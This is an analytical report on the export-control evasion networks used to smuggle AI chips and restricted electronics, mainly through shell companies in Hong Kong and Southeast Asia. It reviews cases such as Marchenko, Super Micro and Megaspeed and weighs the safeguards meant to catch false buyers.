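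Trade statistics miss ordinary smuggling of AI chips, but they may be able to catch a very large diversion through an unusual route. The chips are so expensive that a strategically important quantity can be small in bulk. At an illustrative price of $40,000 per installed H100, a thousand of them, in 125 servers, would cost $40 million, or about 1.5% of the Taiwanese exports to Malaysia reported for April 2025. Those exports had varied by more than a billion dollars between January and April, so nobody could find such a shipment in the monthly totals. A hundred thousand H100s would cost $4 billion, which would be conspicuous almost anywhere, especially in a country with few data centres.

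Individual shipment records are much more promising than totals. In the Russian data that the Institute for Science and International Security examined, all the goods fell under the same four Tier 1 HS codes. But the product descriptions, which importers wrote in their own words, mentioned GPUs and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules (small computers for running AI on devices such as drones), which the codes alone would not have revealed. Shipment records have also helped researchers examine individual buyers of AI chips, such as the Singaporean company Megaspeed.

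So far, investigators have mostly used such records to reconstruct past diversions. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorisation over the mobile network, points out that in several American cases they traced the route from shipping and payment documents months or years after the chips had gone. If customs offices exchanged shipment records as the goods moved, they could notice much sooner that a server had left one country and not arrived in the next. They could also agree on a separate code for AI chips by adding digits to the six-digit international codes, as Russia does in its ten-digit codes. This would make honest trade easier to count, though a smuggler could still declare the chips as something else.

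In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Zafrul Aziz, said that the US had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. In December 2026 Malaysia asked the US for the importers' names, which suggests that these efforts achieved little.

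## Shell companies and false end users

Even if Malaysia's government obtained the names of the companies that import Nvidia's chips, it would still have to identify the real buyers. A customs officer can count the servers in a crate, but the importer's name only refers to a legal entity, which may have no staff or premises and may belong to another company in another country. To hide the real buyer, smugglers often use a shell company, which is a registered company with little or no business of its own.

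Shell companies are cheap and quick to set up. According to StateWatch, a founder can register a Hong Kong company within 48 hours without living there, and can be its sole director and shareholder. Some of the companies StateWatch found supplying Russia had share capital of between 1 and 100 Hong Kong dollars (at most about 13 US dollars). A local firm called a company secretary files the annual paperwork and often lends the company its address, a service that many honest businesses also use.

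Checking a buyer takes a lot of work. A seller in New York can look up a Hong Kong company in the official register and find a genuine entry, because the company legally exists. But somebody has to go there to learn whether it has a laboratory or a data centre. Reuters journalists visited several exporters named in Russian customs records and found shuttered offices, according to a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. One exporter, Align Trading, had sent Russia two consignments of French semiconductors worth about $1 million each. Its address was a mouldy room stacked with hundreds of letters from the companies registry.

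Foreign officials get limited help from Hong Kong with such checks. Its government enforces only United Nations sanctions. StateWatch points out that the EU's customs agreement with Hong Kong doesn't oblige its authorities to verify whether an invoice or certificate is authentic, although the EU's agreement with mainland China does require this.

### The Marchenko case

One of the best-documented false end users bought tiny displays that can be used in medical imaging, rifle scopes and night-vision goggles. The FBI's complaint, *United States of America v. Maxim Marchenko* (U.S. Department of Justice), does not name the American manufacturer, but *Sanctions hit the bull's eye* (The Insider) identifies it as eMagin. Between 2017 and 2021, a Russian company called Radiofid ordered more than 5,000 displays from eMagin, saying they were for rescue kits. In February 2022, eMagin's board decided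 to stop selling to Russia.

A few weeks later, on 24 March 2022, a new customer filled in a questionnaire for the display manufacturer eMagin. "Amy Chan", purchase manager of Alice Components in Hong Kong, wrote that the displays would go into electron microscopes for medical research in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Europe, and that she expected to buy 3,000 to 5,000 a year. The FBI concluded that "Amy Chan" was a false name used by an employee of a Russian electronics seller. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, operated Alice Components.

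That summer eMagin sent 500 displays, worth about $292,000, to a Hong Kong freight forwarder. The export filings listed Hong Kong as the destination and the forwarder as the ultimate consignee, the party meant to end up with the goods. Forwarders move goods for other people, so someone should have questioned this entry. The US agencies with access to the filings received a declaration that was false in its most important field, and eMagin had apparently passed on the false information in good faith.

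When Chan wanted 2,000 more displays, the manufacturer's account manager asked her to confirm that they were not for Russia or Ukraine, and she did. In September she named China's National Health Commission as the final recipient. Searching a sanctions list for Alice Components would probably have turned up nothing. But RG Solutions, the company that paid for the order, was at the same Hong Kong address to which eMagin had sent displays for Radiofid. Comparing the payer's address with old delivery addresses could have connected the new customer to the Russian one.

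By November the FBI was involved, and on its instructions eMagin turned down the larger order and referred Chan to a distributor that was an FBI front. The FBI shipped 50 displays, and over the next few days someone tracked the parcel from IP addresses linked to NPC Granat, a Russian electronics company that the US had blacklisted in 2016. Marchenko was arrested in September 2023. His companies had by then sent more than $1.6 million to the US, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian International Money Launderer Sentenced To Three Years In Prison* (2024).

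The prosecution concerned one product from one manufacturer, a small part of what Marchenko's companies sold. Sayari (2024), a company that sells corporate and trade data, found at least 2,771 shipments from his companies to more than 40 Russian firms. According to The Insider, RG Solutions alone brought $22 million of goods into Russia between March 2022 and July 2023. Marchenko also followed the research on his trade, and in December 2022 he sent a colleague a link to Reuters' investigation of Russian import records.

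### Companies that share an address

Many front companies belong to groups. Krolik and Mozur traced one group to 135 Bonham Strand in Hong Kong, where nobody answered the office door. By 2022, two Russian businessmen, Alexey Chichenev and Mikhail Vinogradov, controlled at least 11 companies at that address. Only two of the companies had sold chips to Russia before the invasion, but others soon began to. Chichenev told the reporters that he had been helping a friend of a friend in Moscow and didn't know who was behind the companies.

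Chichenev had controlled one of the 11, Saril Overseas, since 2008. Saril had no recorded exports to Russia until July 2022, and then sold nearly $9 million of restricted semiconductors there. A seller suspicious only of new companies would not have suspected it.

The Russian buyers were just as easy to replace. By the time the US Treasury sanctioned Staut, a Russian military electronics supplier, in July 2023, companies at 135 Bonham Strand had sold it more than $21 million of restricted chips. Within months, several of these sellers were shipping to Chipdevice and Leningrad Microwaves, two other Russian companies that shared ownership with Staut. The US sanctioned Chipdevice by the end of the year but had not sanctioned Leningrad Microwaves a year after sanctioning Staut.

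Data on the age of such companies come mainly from StateWatch's study of 55 Hong Kong suppliers. Of these, 21 (about 38%) were founded after the invasion, which suggests that people set up many of them to evade sanctions, but the other 34 were older. At the time of the study, sanctions covered 17 of the 55, but only about 10% of those founded in 2023 and none of those founded in 2024.

*Bypassing the Blockade*, a study published in February 2026 by the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, documented more than $200 million of high-priority goods from 28 European manufacturers and Polish subsidiaries that reached Russia, according to StateWatch's *At Least $200M Worth of Microchips, Military and Dual-Use Equipment Reached Russia*. The foundation is an advocacy group, but it worked from customs data, company registers and Ukraine's list of parts found in Russian weapons. Seven traders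 appeared repeatedly, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026).

The most active of them, Woeroon Electronic Sourcing, and its sister company in Shenzhen made over 25,000 shipments to Russia between 2022 and 2024, worth $27.9 million. No government had sanctioned Woeroon. The next largest, YW NL E-Commerce, made over 22,000 shipments, and only the United Kingdom had sanctioned it. YW NL advertised European chip brands on its websites, including in Russian. These traders had no need to replace their companies, because most governments had not sanctioned them. Officials had failed to list large suppliers that had been trading for years, as well as new fronts, which are usually said to appear faster than officials can list them.

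Woeroon's shipments were worth about $1,100 on average. At the earlier illustrative price of $40,000 per H100, an eight-chip server costs as much as nearly 300 such shipments. A front company for AI chips can therefore make far fewer purchases, but each is large enough to justify the seller spending time checking the customer.

### How long a front company lasts

No study gives an average lifespan for front companies, but one network's history gives some idea of the range. Emily Liu, a Chinese national, and her associates are accused of buying American parts for Iran's military since 2007. The dates in the table come from *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks arms proliferation.

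| Company | Founded or in use by | US sanctions | Time before sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytronic | 2014 | July 2017 | About 3 years |
| Raybeam Optronics | 2015 | July 2017 | About 2 years |
| Innovia Electronic Technology | 2017 | October 2025 | About 8 years |
| Unico Shipping | Early 2024 | June 2025 | Over a year |
| Micro Device | 2024 | October 2025 | 1–2 years |

The network dissolved Raytronic and Raybeam after the US sanctioned them. Innovia was founded the same year and at first shared their company secretary. The intervals cover only companies that the US eventually caught, so they leave out any that are still trading. Even the shortest interval would be long enough to buy a data centre's worth of AI chips.

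### Huawei's orders at TSMC

Even a foundry may be deceived about who its chips are for. It should be harder to deceive than a distributor, because it has relatively few customers and its engineers spend months with each of them preparing a new chip for production. In October 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei had ordered processors for its Ascend 910B, an AI chip, from TSMC through the Chinese company Sophgo. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce. Taiwanese industry sources said that third parties placed such orders and shipped the processors to China, where other companies turned them into finished AI chips.

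Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million TSMC dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, according to *The H20 Problem* by IFP, an American policy institute. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number at more than 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two dies, so this would be enough for about 1.45 million chips if none failed in assembly. Patel and his colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. They argue that these numbers would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

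Evidence from a finished product seems to have exposed the arrangement. An industry source cited by TrendForce said that a version of the 910B had been found to contain a TSMC processor. Huawei already had the dies by then, and correcting the customer's file could not get them back.

In 2025 the US government was considering a $1 billion fine for TSMC, according to IFP. It had already introduced the foundry rule described earlier, which presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled. That presumption is a better safeguard than asking customers more questions. Under the earlier approach, a customer could avoid the controls with a false name and a plausible purpose. Now the chip's design triggers the control and the foundry needs a reason to lift it, so the customer would have to disguise the product as well.

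Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies at TSMC, for network switches and for data-centre processors made with a more advanced technology than the Ascend dies. If so, the rule had not ended the use of false customers to order non-AI chips. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the Ascend order.

### The signs that exposed false buyers

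The same few warning signs recur in these cases. Each also has innocent explanations, so a seller who refused every customer who showed one would lose a lot of legitimate business.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recent registration | 21 of the 55 Hong Kong suppliers studied by StateWatch | Honest new businesses are new too |
| Address shared with many companies | 135 Bonham Strand | The address belongs to a company secretary |
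| Unrelated line of business | Namfleg, a jewellery retailer, paid for microdisplays; in an AI chip case, the buyer was called Janford Realtor | Companies diversify and pay each other's bills |
| Order larger than the buyer could use | 3,000–5,000 displays a year for electron microscopes | A distributor may be buying for many customers |
| Freight forwarder as the final recipient | The first microdisplay order | The buyer collects goods from its forwarder |
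| New customer soon after another is cut off | Alice Components, after eMagin stopped selling to Radiofid | Coincidence |

Signs in combination are more persuasive. Alice Components showed at least three of them, and its payments came from companies with other names.

For AI chips, the most useful check is probably whether the buyer can use the order. A thousand H100s in servers need more than a megawatt of electricity, with cooling to match. A shell company would find it much harder to produce a data centre with a contract for that much power than to write "AI research" on a form. It could claim to be renting space in someone else's data centre, and the seller would then have to ask the operator.

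### Blacklists of companies and addresses

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties to whom exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. The US Treasury keeps separate sanctions lists. Honest sellers can check buyers against these lists, and a listing can cut a large supplier off from banks and customers who obey US law. But listing a company does little to stop the people who ran it if they can start another.

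Evaders sometimes make little effort to hide their link to a sanctioned company. The US sanctioned Sinno Electronics, a Hong Kong company, in 2022. Associated companies, including Sinno Group Limited, continued to ship restricted products to Russia, according to Kharon's *Hong Kong Network of Firms Suspected of Evasion*. A seller checking only for exact matches with names on the sanctions list would have missed Sinno Group Limited.

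Since 2024 BIS has also listed addresses, and exporters need a licence to send any item that the Commerce Department controls to them. The list has 18 addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey, all connected to company secretaries or similar firms. More than 1,400 companies and other entities were using the first 16 addresses on the list, according to figures from the risk-data company Kharon that the Wisconsin Project reports. The licence requirement applies to a new company at one of these addresses from its first day, even if US officials don't yet know about it. It also applies to honest tenants, which gives them a reason to leave and gives company secretaries a reason to be more careful about clients.

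Company secretaries can also move. In June 2024 BIS listed the office of the company secretary Tenyan in Hong Kong's Ho King Commercial Center, and within about a month Tenyan had moved to another building. In October 2025 BIS listed Room 1605 in the same centre, but the company secretary there, HK Jinzhong, had already left in January. However, Jinzhong did stop representing two companies in the Liu network about a month after the US sanctioned them. For the policy to work well, BIS would have to list new addresses almost as soon as company secretaries moved in.

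*Bypassing the Blockade* recommends sanctions on the people in charge, to stop them from forming new companies, ICIJ reports. This seems sensible because people are harder to replace than companies, but officials first have to identify the right person. The only publicly listed director of Alburton Enterprises, which shipped more than $9 million of restricted technology to Russia, was a retired man in a Toronto suburb. He told Krolik and Mozur that he had not heard from the company in nine years.

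### Ownership tests

Another approach is to extend each listing automatically to the companies that a listed company owns. BIS did this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which requires exporters to treat a buyer as listed if one or more listed companies own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a buyer that is 30% owned by one listed company and 25% by another. The US Treasury has long applied a similar rule to its own sanctions.

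BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The rule would apply again from 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

The rule stops a listed company from buying through its declared subsidiaries. It would have been much less effective against the networks described here, because individuals owned most of their companies, at least on paper. Checking the founders' nationality would not have worked much better, since Russian citizens had founded only eight of the 55 suppliers that StateWatch examined.

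The headquarters test for AI chips, described earlier, doesn't depend on a list, so it covers a new subsidiary as soon as it exists. It works best for large companies that publish accounts and want to obey the law. If a buyer conceals its parent company, the test is only as reliable as the ownership records.

Those records can be poor even for very large buyers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and newspapers have called it the largest such importer in Southeast Asia. In September 2026, after press coverage and US scrutiny of the company, C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that specialises in illicit networks, published an analysis that described a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Governments can demand documents that C4ADS could not, but server sellers usually cannot, so a seller would have had great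 difficulty certifying where Megaspeed's ultimate parent was.

### Customer checks by sellers

Exporters already carry out know-your-customer checks. They mostly collect the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compare these with the local company register. For high-risk buyers, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also establish who ultimately owns the company, who runs it and where the chips will be, and then screen those names against the US government's lists. Commercial software can search corporate records for hidden connections, but its data may be incomplete or out of date.

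The two authors rate these enhanced checks as medium in effectiveness, meaning that the checks provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer could evade them. They rate comparing the declared use with the buyer's line of business as low, because a smuggler could set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order. The authors based these ratings on their own judgement, without empirical testing.

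The eMagin case broadly supports them. The manufacturer asked about the end user several times and recorded the answers, which were false. Its questions didn't stop the first 500 displays, but they were worth asking because they produced a signed statement that later helped the FBI show deceit. A check at the time of sale also cannot show what an honest buyer might do with the goods a year later.

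A seller may prefer not to look too closely at a good customer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors review the checks and that BIS compare the reports it receives with licences and shipment records. The comparison would reveal when an exporter had filed no report on a customer that received a large number of chips. It would be especially useful in a declaration regime because it doesn't rely on anyone recognising a shell company.

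Ordinary components are harder for their manufacturers to track than Nvidia's AI chips. Customs records from March 2022 to February 2024 include more than 7,600 shipments of STMicroelectronics products through Hong Kong to Russia, worth $80.2 million. According to StateWatch, the company's factories in Malaysia, China and Morocco had made most of these products, so they never crossed a European border. Infineon, another chip maker, told ICIJ that it was "extremely challenging" to monitor resale over a product's whole life. Nvidia also said that it couldn't track products after sale when Reuters asked about its small Jetson computers, which are available second-hand. A maker of AI servers, by contrast, could reasonably keep a record of each server and ask later where it was.

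### The fall in transshipment in 2024

The most encouraging figures on enforcement against these networks come from an unnamed US Commerce Department official, who told Reuters that shipments of high-priority goods to Russia between January and May 2024 fell by 28% through Hong Kong and 19% through mainland China. The Standard's version of the Reuters report doesn't give the comparison period. The official credited aggressive enforcement and talks with the companies whose products were turning up on the battlefield.

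Pressure on banks probably helped too. In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the US to punish foreign banks that supported Russia's military industry, even if they had broken no US sanctions. Treasury officials visited Hong Kong and warned that banks could lose access to the American market. StateWatch reports that the city's largest banks were refusing payments from Russia in 2024, and also credits tighter Chinese banking policy.

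Banks are likely to be a stronger point of control than the companies themselves, because a trader can replace a shell company in two days, while banks are few and have licences and large legitimate businesses to lose. Before the executive order, some bank staff had been less cautious. In December 2021 Marchenko forwarded a message, apparently from a vice president of a foreign bank, about how to describe his payments. The FBI agent who wrote the U.S. Department of Justice complaint believed that this was advice on avoiding sanctions.

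The measures overlapped, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The figures also came from an official assessing their own department's work, who declined to share the full data with Reuters. The remaining trade was large. Separate customs data from C4ADS showed $750 million of high-priority goods going through Hong Kong in the last five months of 2023, so a 28% reduction from that rate would still have left more than $100 million a month.

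Both routes declined, so the fall does not seem to have been simply a move from Hong Kong to the mainland. The Chinese figures described earlier for the first half of 2025 were about 7% lower than a year before, so the reported trade had not rebounded. China's share of Russia's supply had also grown, which is hard to reconcile with a large shift to other countries. The EU's sanctions envoy has said that 70 to 80% of Russia's Western battlefield and dual-use inputs travel through China or Hong Kong, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian businessman runs Hong Kong pipeline feeding European electronics*. But these figures could miss trade that had moved to the UAE, an obvious alternative route.

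There is no good public measure of what happened next in Hong Kong itself. The figures that *Bypassing the Blockade* gives for the largest traders stop in 2024. StateWatch thinks the US became less inclined to act against banks after President Trump returned to office, which could have allowed some of the trade to recover. The Commerce Department official described the department's source only as one "related to imports into Russia". If it drew on the Russian customs database, where records of electronics began to disappear around the end of 2024, the department may no longer be able to repeat the measurement.

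## The AI chip smuggling cases and how each came to light

Prosecutors in a smuggling case usually have to identify the false statement, so court papers show which declarations smugglers lied in and sometimes how they were caught. Between President Trump's return to office and 16 November 2026, the US charged 17 people in six semiconductor investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases.

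The table below covers nine cases. Many of the quantities come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which collected public allegations and estimated how many chips each involved. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises US court records, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the evidence in several of the same cases. The dates for the Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles cases come from the Justice Department's 2025 announcements. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

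| Case | Quantity | Declared user or destination | False declaration | What exposed it | First shipment to charges | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold; at least $510 million allegedly diverted to China in spring 2025 | A company in Southeast Asia | End user | Seller's compliance staff had doubts; messages and camera footage became evidence | 2 to 2½ years | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
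| English, Kelly and Zheng | 750 servers ordered, then 500 more; no delivery | Companies in Thailand | End user | Chip maker could not verify the buyer; messages became evidence | No shipment; 29 months from first order | Charged March 2026 |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million shipped or attempted; 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Customers in the US and third countries | Buyers and contents | – | About 1 year | Guilty plea |
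| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s shipped; two larger attempts failed | A Florida property company | The buyer's business | – | 13 months | Charged November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | About 1,600 H100s | Malaysia and Singapore | Destination | Payments came from China and Hong Kong; messages on phones | Up to 34 months | Charged August 2025 |
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | About 15,600 H100s | Companies in Singapore | End user | Anonymous tip | 1 to 2 years | Charged February 2025 |
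| Greg Lui | Over $300 million | – | – | – | – | Charged October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | – | – | – | – | Nine people indicted August 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | 136,000 GPUs imported, about 86,000 found on site | Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia | None established | US government monitoring | – | No charges by 1 December 2026 |

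Most of these rows contain allegations. EconoTimes found guilty pleas and judgments across five US prosecutions with 14 defendants, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Even a guilty plea does not confirm the quantities, because a defendant can admit to a conspiracy without admitting to every server prosecutors counted.

### Super Micro

Between 2024 and 2025, the server builder Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a single company in Southeast Asia, identified in court papers as Company-1. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with sending many of the servers on to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, general manager of the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

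The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to place the orders. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the US, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. On this account, the servers did go to Taiwan and then to Company-1, so the shipping papers for those stages could have been accurate. The lie was about the end user, and a customs officer could not have discovered it by opening a crate.

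Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there, but do not say how many. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the smugglers had diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion. It estimated that the full amount would buy about 80,000 chips, around half of them B200s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's.

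As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's own compliance staff put its shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers. The conspirators allegedly used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

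The leases suggest that somebody at Super Micro had asked whether the buyer could use what it was buying. But a lease is easy to forge, and asking the landlord would have been a better test.

The case also weakens the argument that records are most reliable near the start of the supply chain, where large companies keep them. Super Micro, which has a lot to lose, is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the people charged deceived the company. But if the allegations are true, one of its founders helped a customer get past its checks.

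Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Liaw's part in the scheme is therefore still an allegation, as is the total value of the servers that reached China.

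Accounts of the indictment differ on when the scheme began. Freifeld dates the start to around 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) gives October 2023.

### An order that failed a customer check

In the case against Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, a check on the buyer did work. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, supposedly for an end user in Thailand. Of these, 600 would have contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. In February 2024 the Californian company that made the chips tried to verify the end user and failed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the sale fell through.

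Two months later English went back to the same seller on behalf of a second Thai company. He asked for another 500 servers and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. This deal also failed, but his return shows how easily a smuggler who can produce another front company can try again after a refusal. This seller could remember English from the earlier order, but a different seller would not have known about it unless the two sellers shared information.

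Much of the evidence consists of the group's own messages. According to Gerut, Kelly drafted a pitch to potential partners, and Zheng told him to delete every reference to China. When Kelly answered that other people already had these details, Zheng allegedly replied, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." Screenshots of the exchange are now in the court record. The three men were arrested in March 2026, about two years after the chip maker's check, and it is unclear whether that check helped bring in the investigators.

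### The Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles cases

The people behind Hao Global allegedly lied about the goods themselves. Prosecutors say workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The $160 million in the table includes attempted exports. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China. A false label like this would defeat any tracking system that searched customs records for "Nvidia", though an officer who opened the box might still recognise the hardware.

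In the Tampa case, the false declaration concerned the buyer. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, bought Nvidia GPUs as a front for customers in China. The group allegedly shipped 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. A seller who compared the order with the buyer's business should have had questions, but the first purchases went through.

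ALX Solutions declared Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations for its shipments. The US did not then require a licence for either country, so the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left. According to the Justice Department's announcement of the charges in August 2025, export records showed about 20 shipments to freight companies in the two countries, but the declared recipients did not appear to have paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China. Agents later searched ALX's office and found messages on the owners' phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

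Comparing export filings with bank records revealed the discrepancy. An official who read only the filings could not have seen it, because an export filing does not show who paid.

### Singapore and Taiwan

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, according to the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Singapore does not have to enforce US export rules, but lying to a supplier is an offence under its own law. A signed end-use statement can therefore support a prosecution in a country that has no applicable export controls of its own.

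Two Epoch AI entries, one for Aperia Cloud Services and one for a man named Li Ming, appear to describe this case. They cover about 15,600 H100s in total, worth $390 million.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that some of Aperia's other purchases, Dell servers, had appeared in Chinese government filings in connection with a Shanghai AI firm, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). The report did not explain how the equipment was acquired. The servers contained the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China and could sell there until the US tightened its rules in October 2023, so a transfer before then could have been lawful.

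In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, the improved version of the B200. Some of the nine reportedly worked for Nvidia, according to Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China and that an inspection failed to expose the scheme. The authorities seized the other 56. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, that would be about 590 chips smuggled into China and about 450 seized.

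As in the Super Micro case, the allegations involve people inside the supply chain. An employee of a chip or server maker knows which customers its compliance staff trust and what documents they expect to see. Customer checks designed to catch dishonest buyers offer much less protection when an employee is helping the buyer.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is the closest case so far to a test of stock accounts for AI chips, because customs data show how much it imported and Nvidia counted what was on site. The company, founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Thairath Online, its customers have included the Chinese company Alibaba. US rules allowed this at the time if the chips stayed outside China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave Megaspeed its approval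 within four days of the company's creation.

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI takes both figures from Bloomberg's reporting. The difference is the number of unaccounted-for chips:

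| | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Imported by November 2025 | At least 136,000 |
| Catalogued on site | About 86,000 |
| Unaccounted for | About 50,000 (37% of imports) |
| Imported in November 2025 alone | At least 17,544 |
| Unaccounted for, if Nvidia counted before any of these arrived | About 32,500 |

At the average value in the customs data, about $34,000 per GPU, the missing 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion.

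The last two rows may cover different periods. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed had imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. The November imports may therefore have arrived too late for Nvidia's count, which would explain about a third of the gap if the customs total includes them.

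There are other innocent explanations. Equipment can wait in storage for a long time, and an inspector who missed a warehouse would have missed everything in it. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that US officials found some of Megaspeed's orders still in boxes at a technology park in Malaysia. A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import data. Megaspeed might also have sold hardware lawfully to another company in the region. A list of imported chips' serial numbers would help test all these explanations, because inspectors could look for particular missing servers instead of comparing two totals.

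Nvidia may also have started with an incomplete list. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 too low. That matches the gap between imports and inventory. If Nvidia looked only for chips in its own sales records, it could have found them all and still missed 50,000. This inference would explain how Nvidia could say that everything was where it should be while customs data pointed to a large shortfall.

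In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that the missing hardware had turned up when it checked more warehouses, but gave no figure for the chips involved. Nvidia also said it had visited eight operators of data centres, yet two of them told Bloomberg that they held no equipment belonging to Megaspeed. Nvidia would not comment on the discrepancy.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement of 23 December 2025, it said that US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out several inspections over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It also threatened legal action against Bloomberg.

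### What the Megaspeed investigations have found since

The U.S. Department of Justice gave the government's account of the inquiry in a November 2026 statement. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for possible semiconductor diversion. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

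That handover is controversial. A New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reported that Commerce's investigators were "deep into" their work when it suddenly stopped. According to unnamed officials, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contacted the investigators in August 2025, and Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December 2026. Singapore has separately confirmed an inquiry into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

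The November 2025 imports came five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had since allowed it to send replacement components, but these imports were 17,544 new chips worth about $787 million. The ban did not stop Megaspeed from receiving Nvidia's chips, which might have come from a server builder or reseller that already had them. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia partner a year later, according to Stanciuc.

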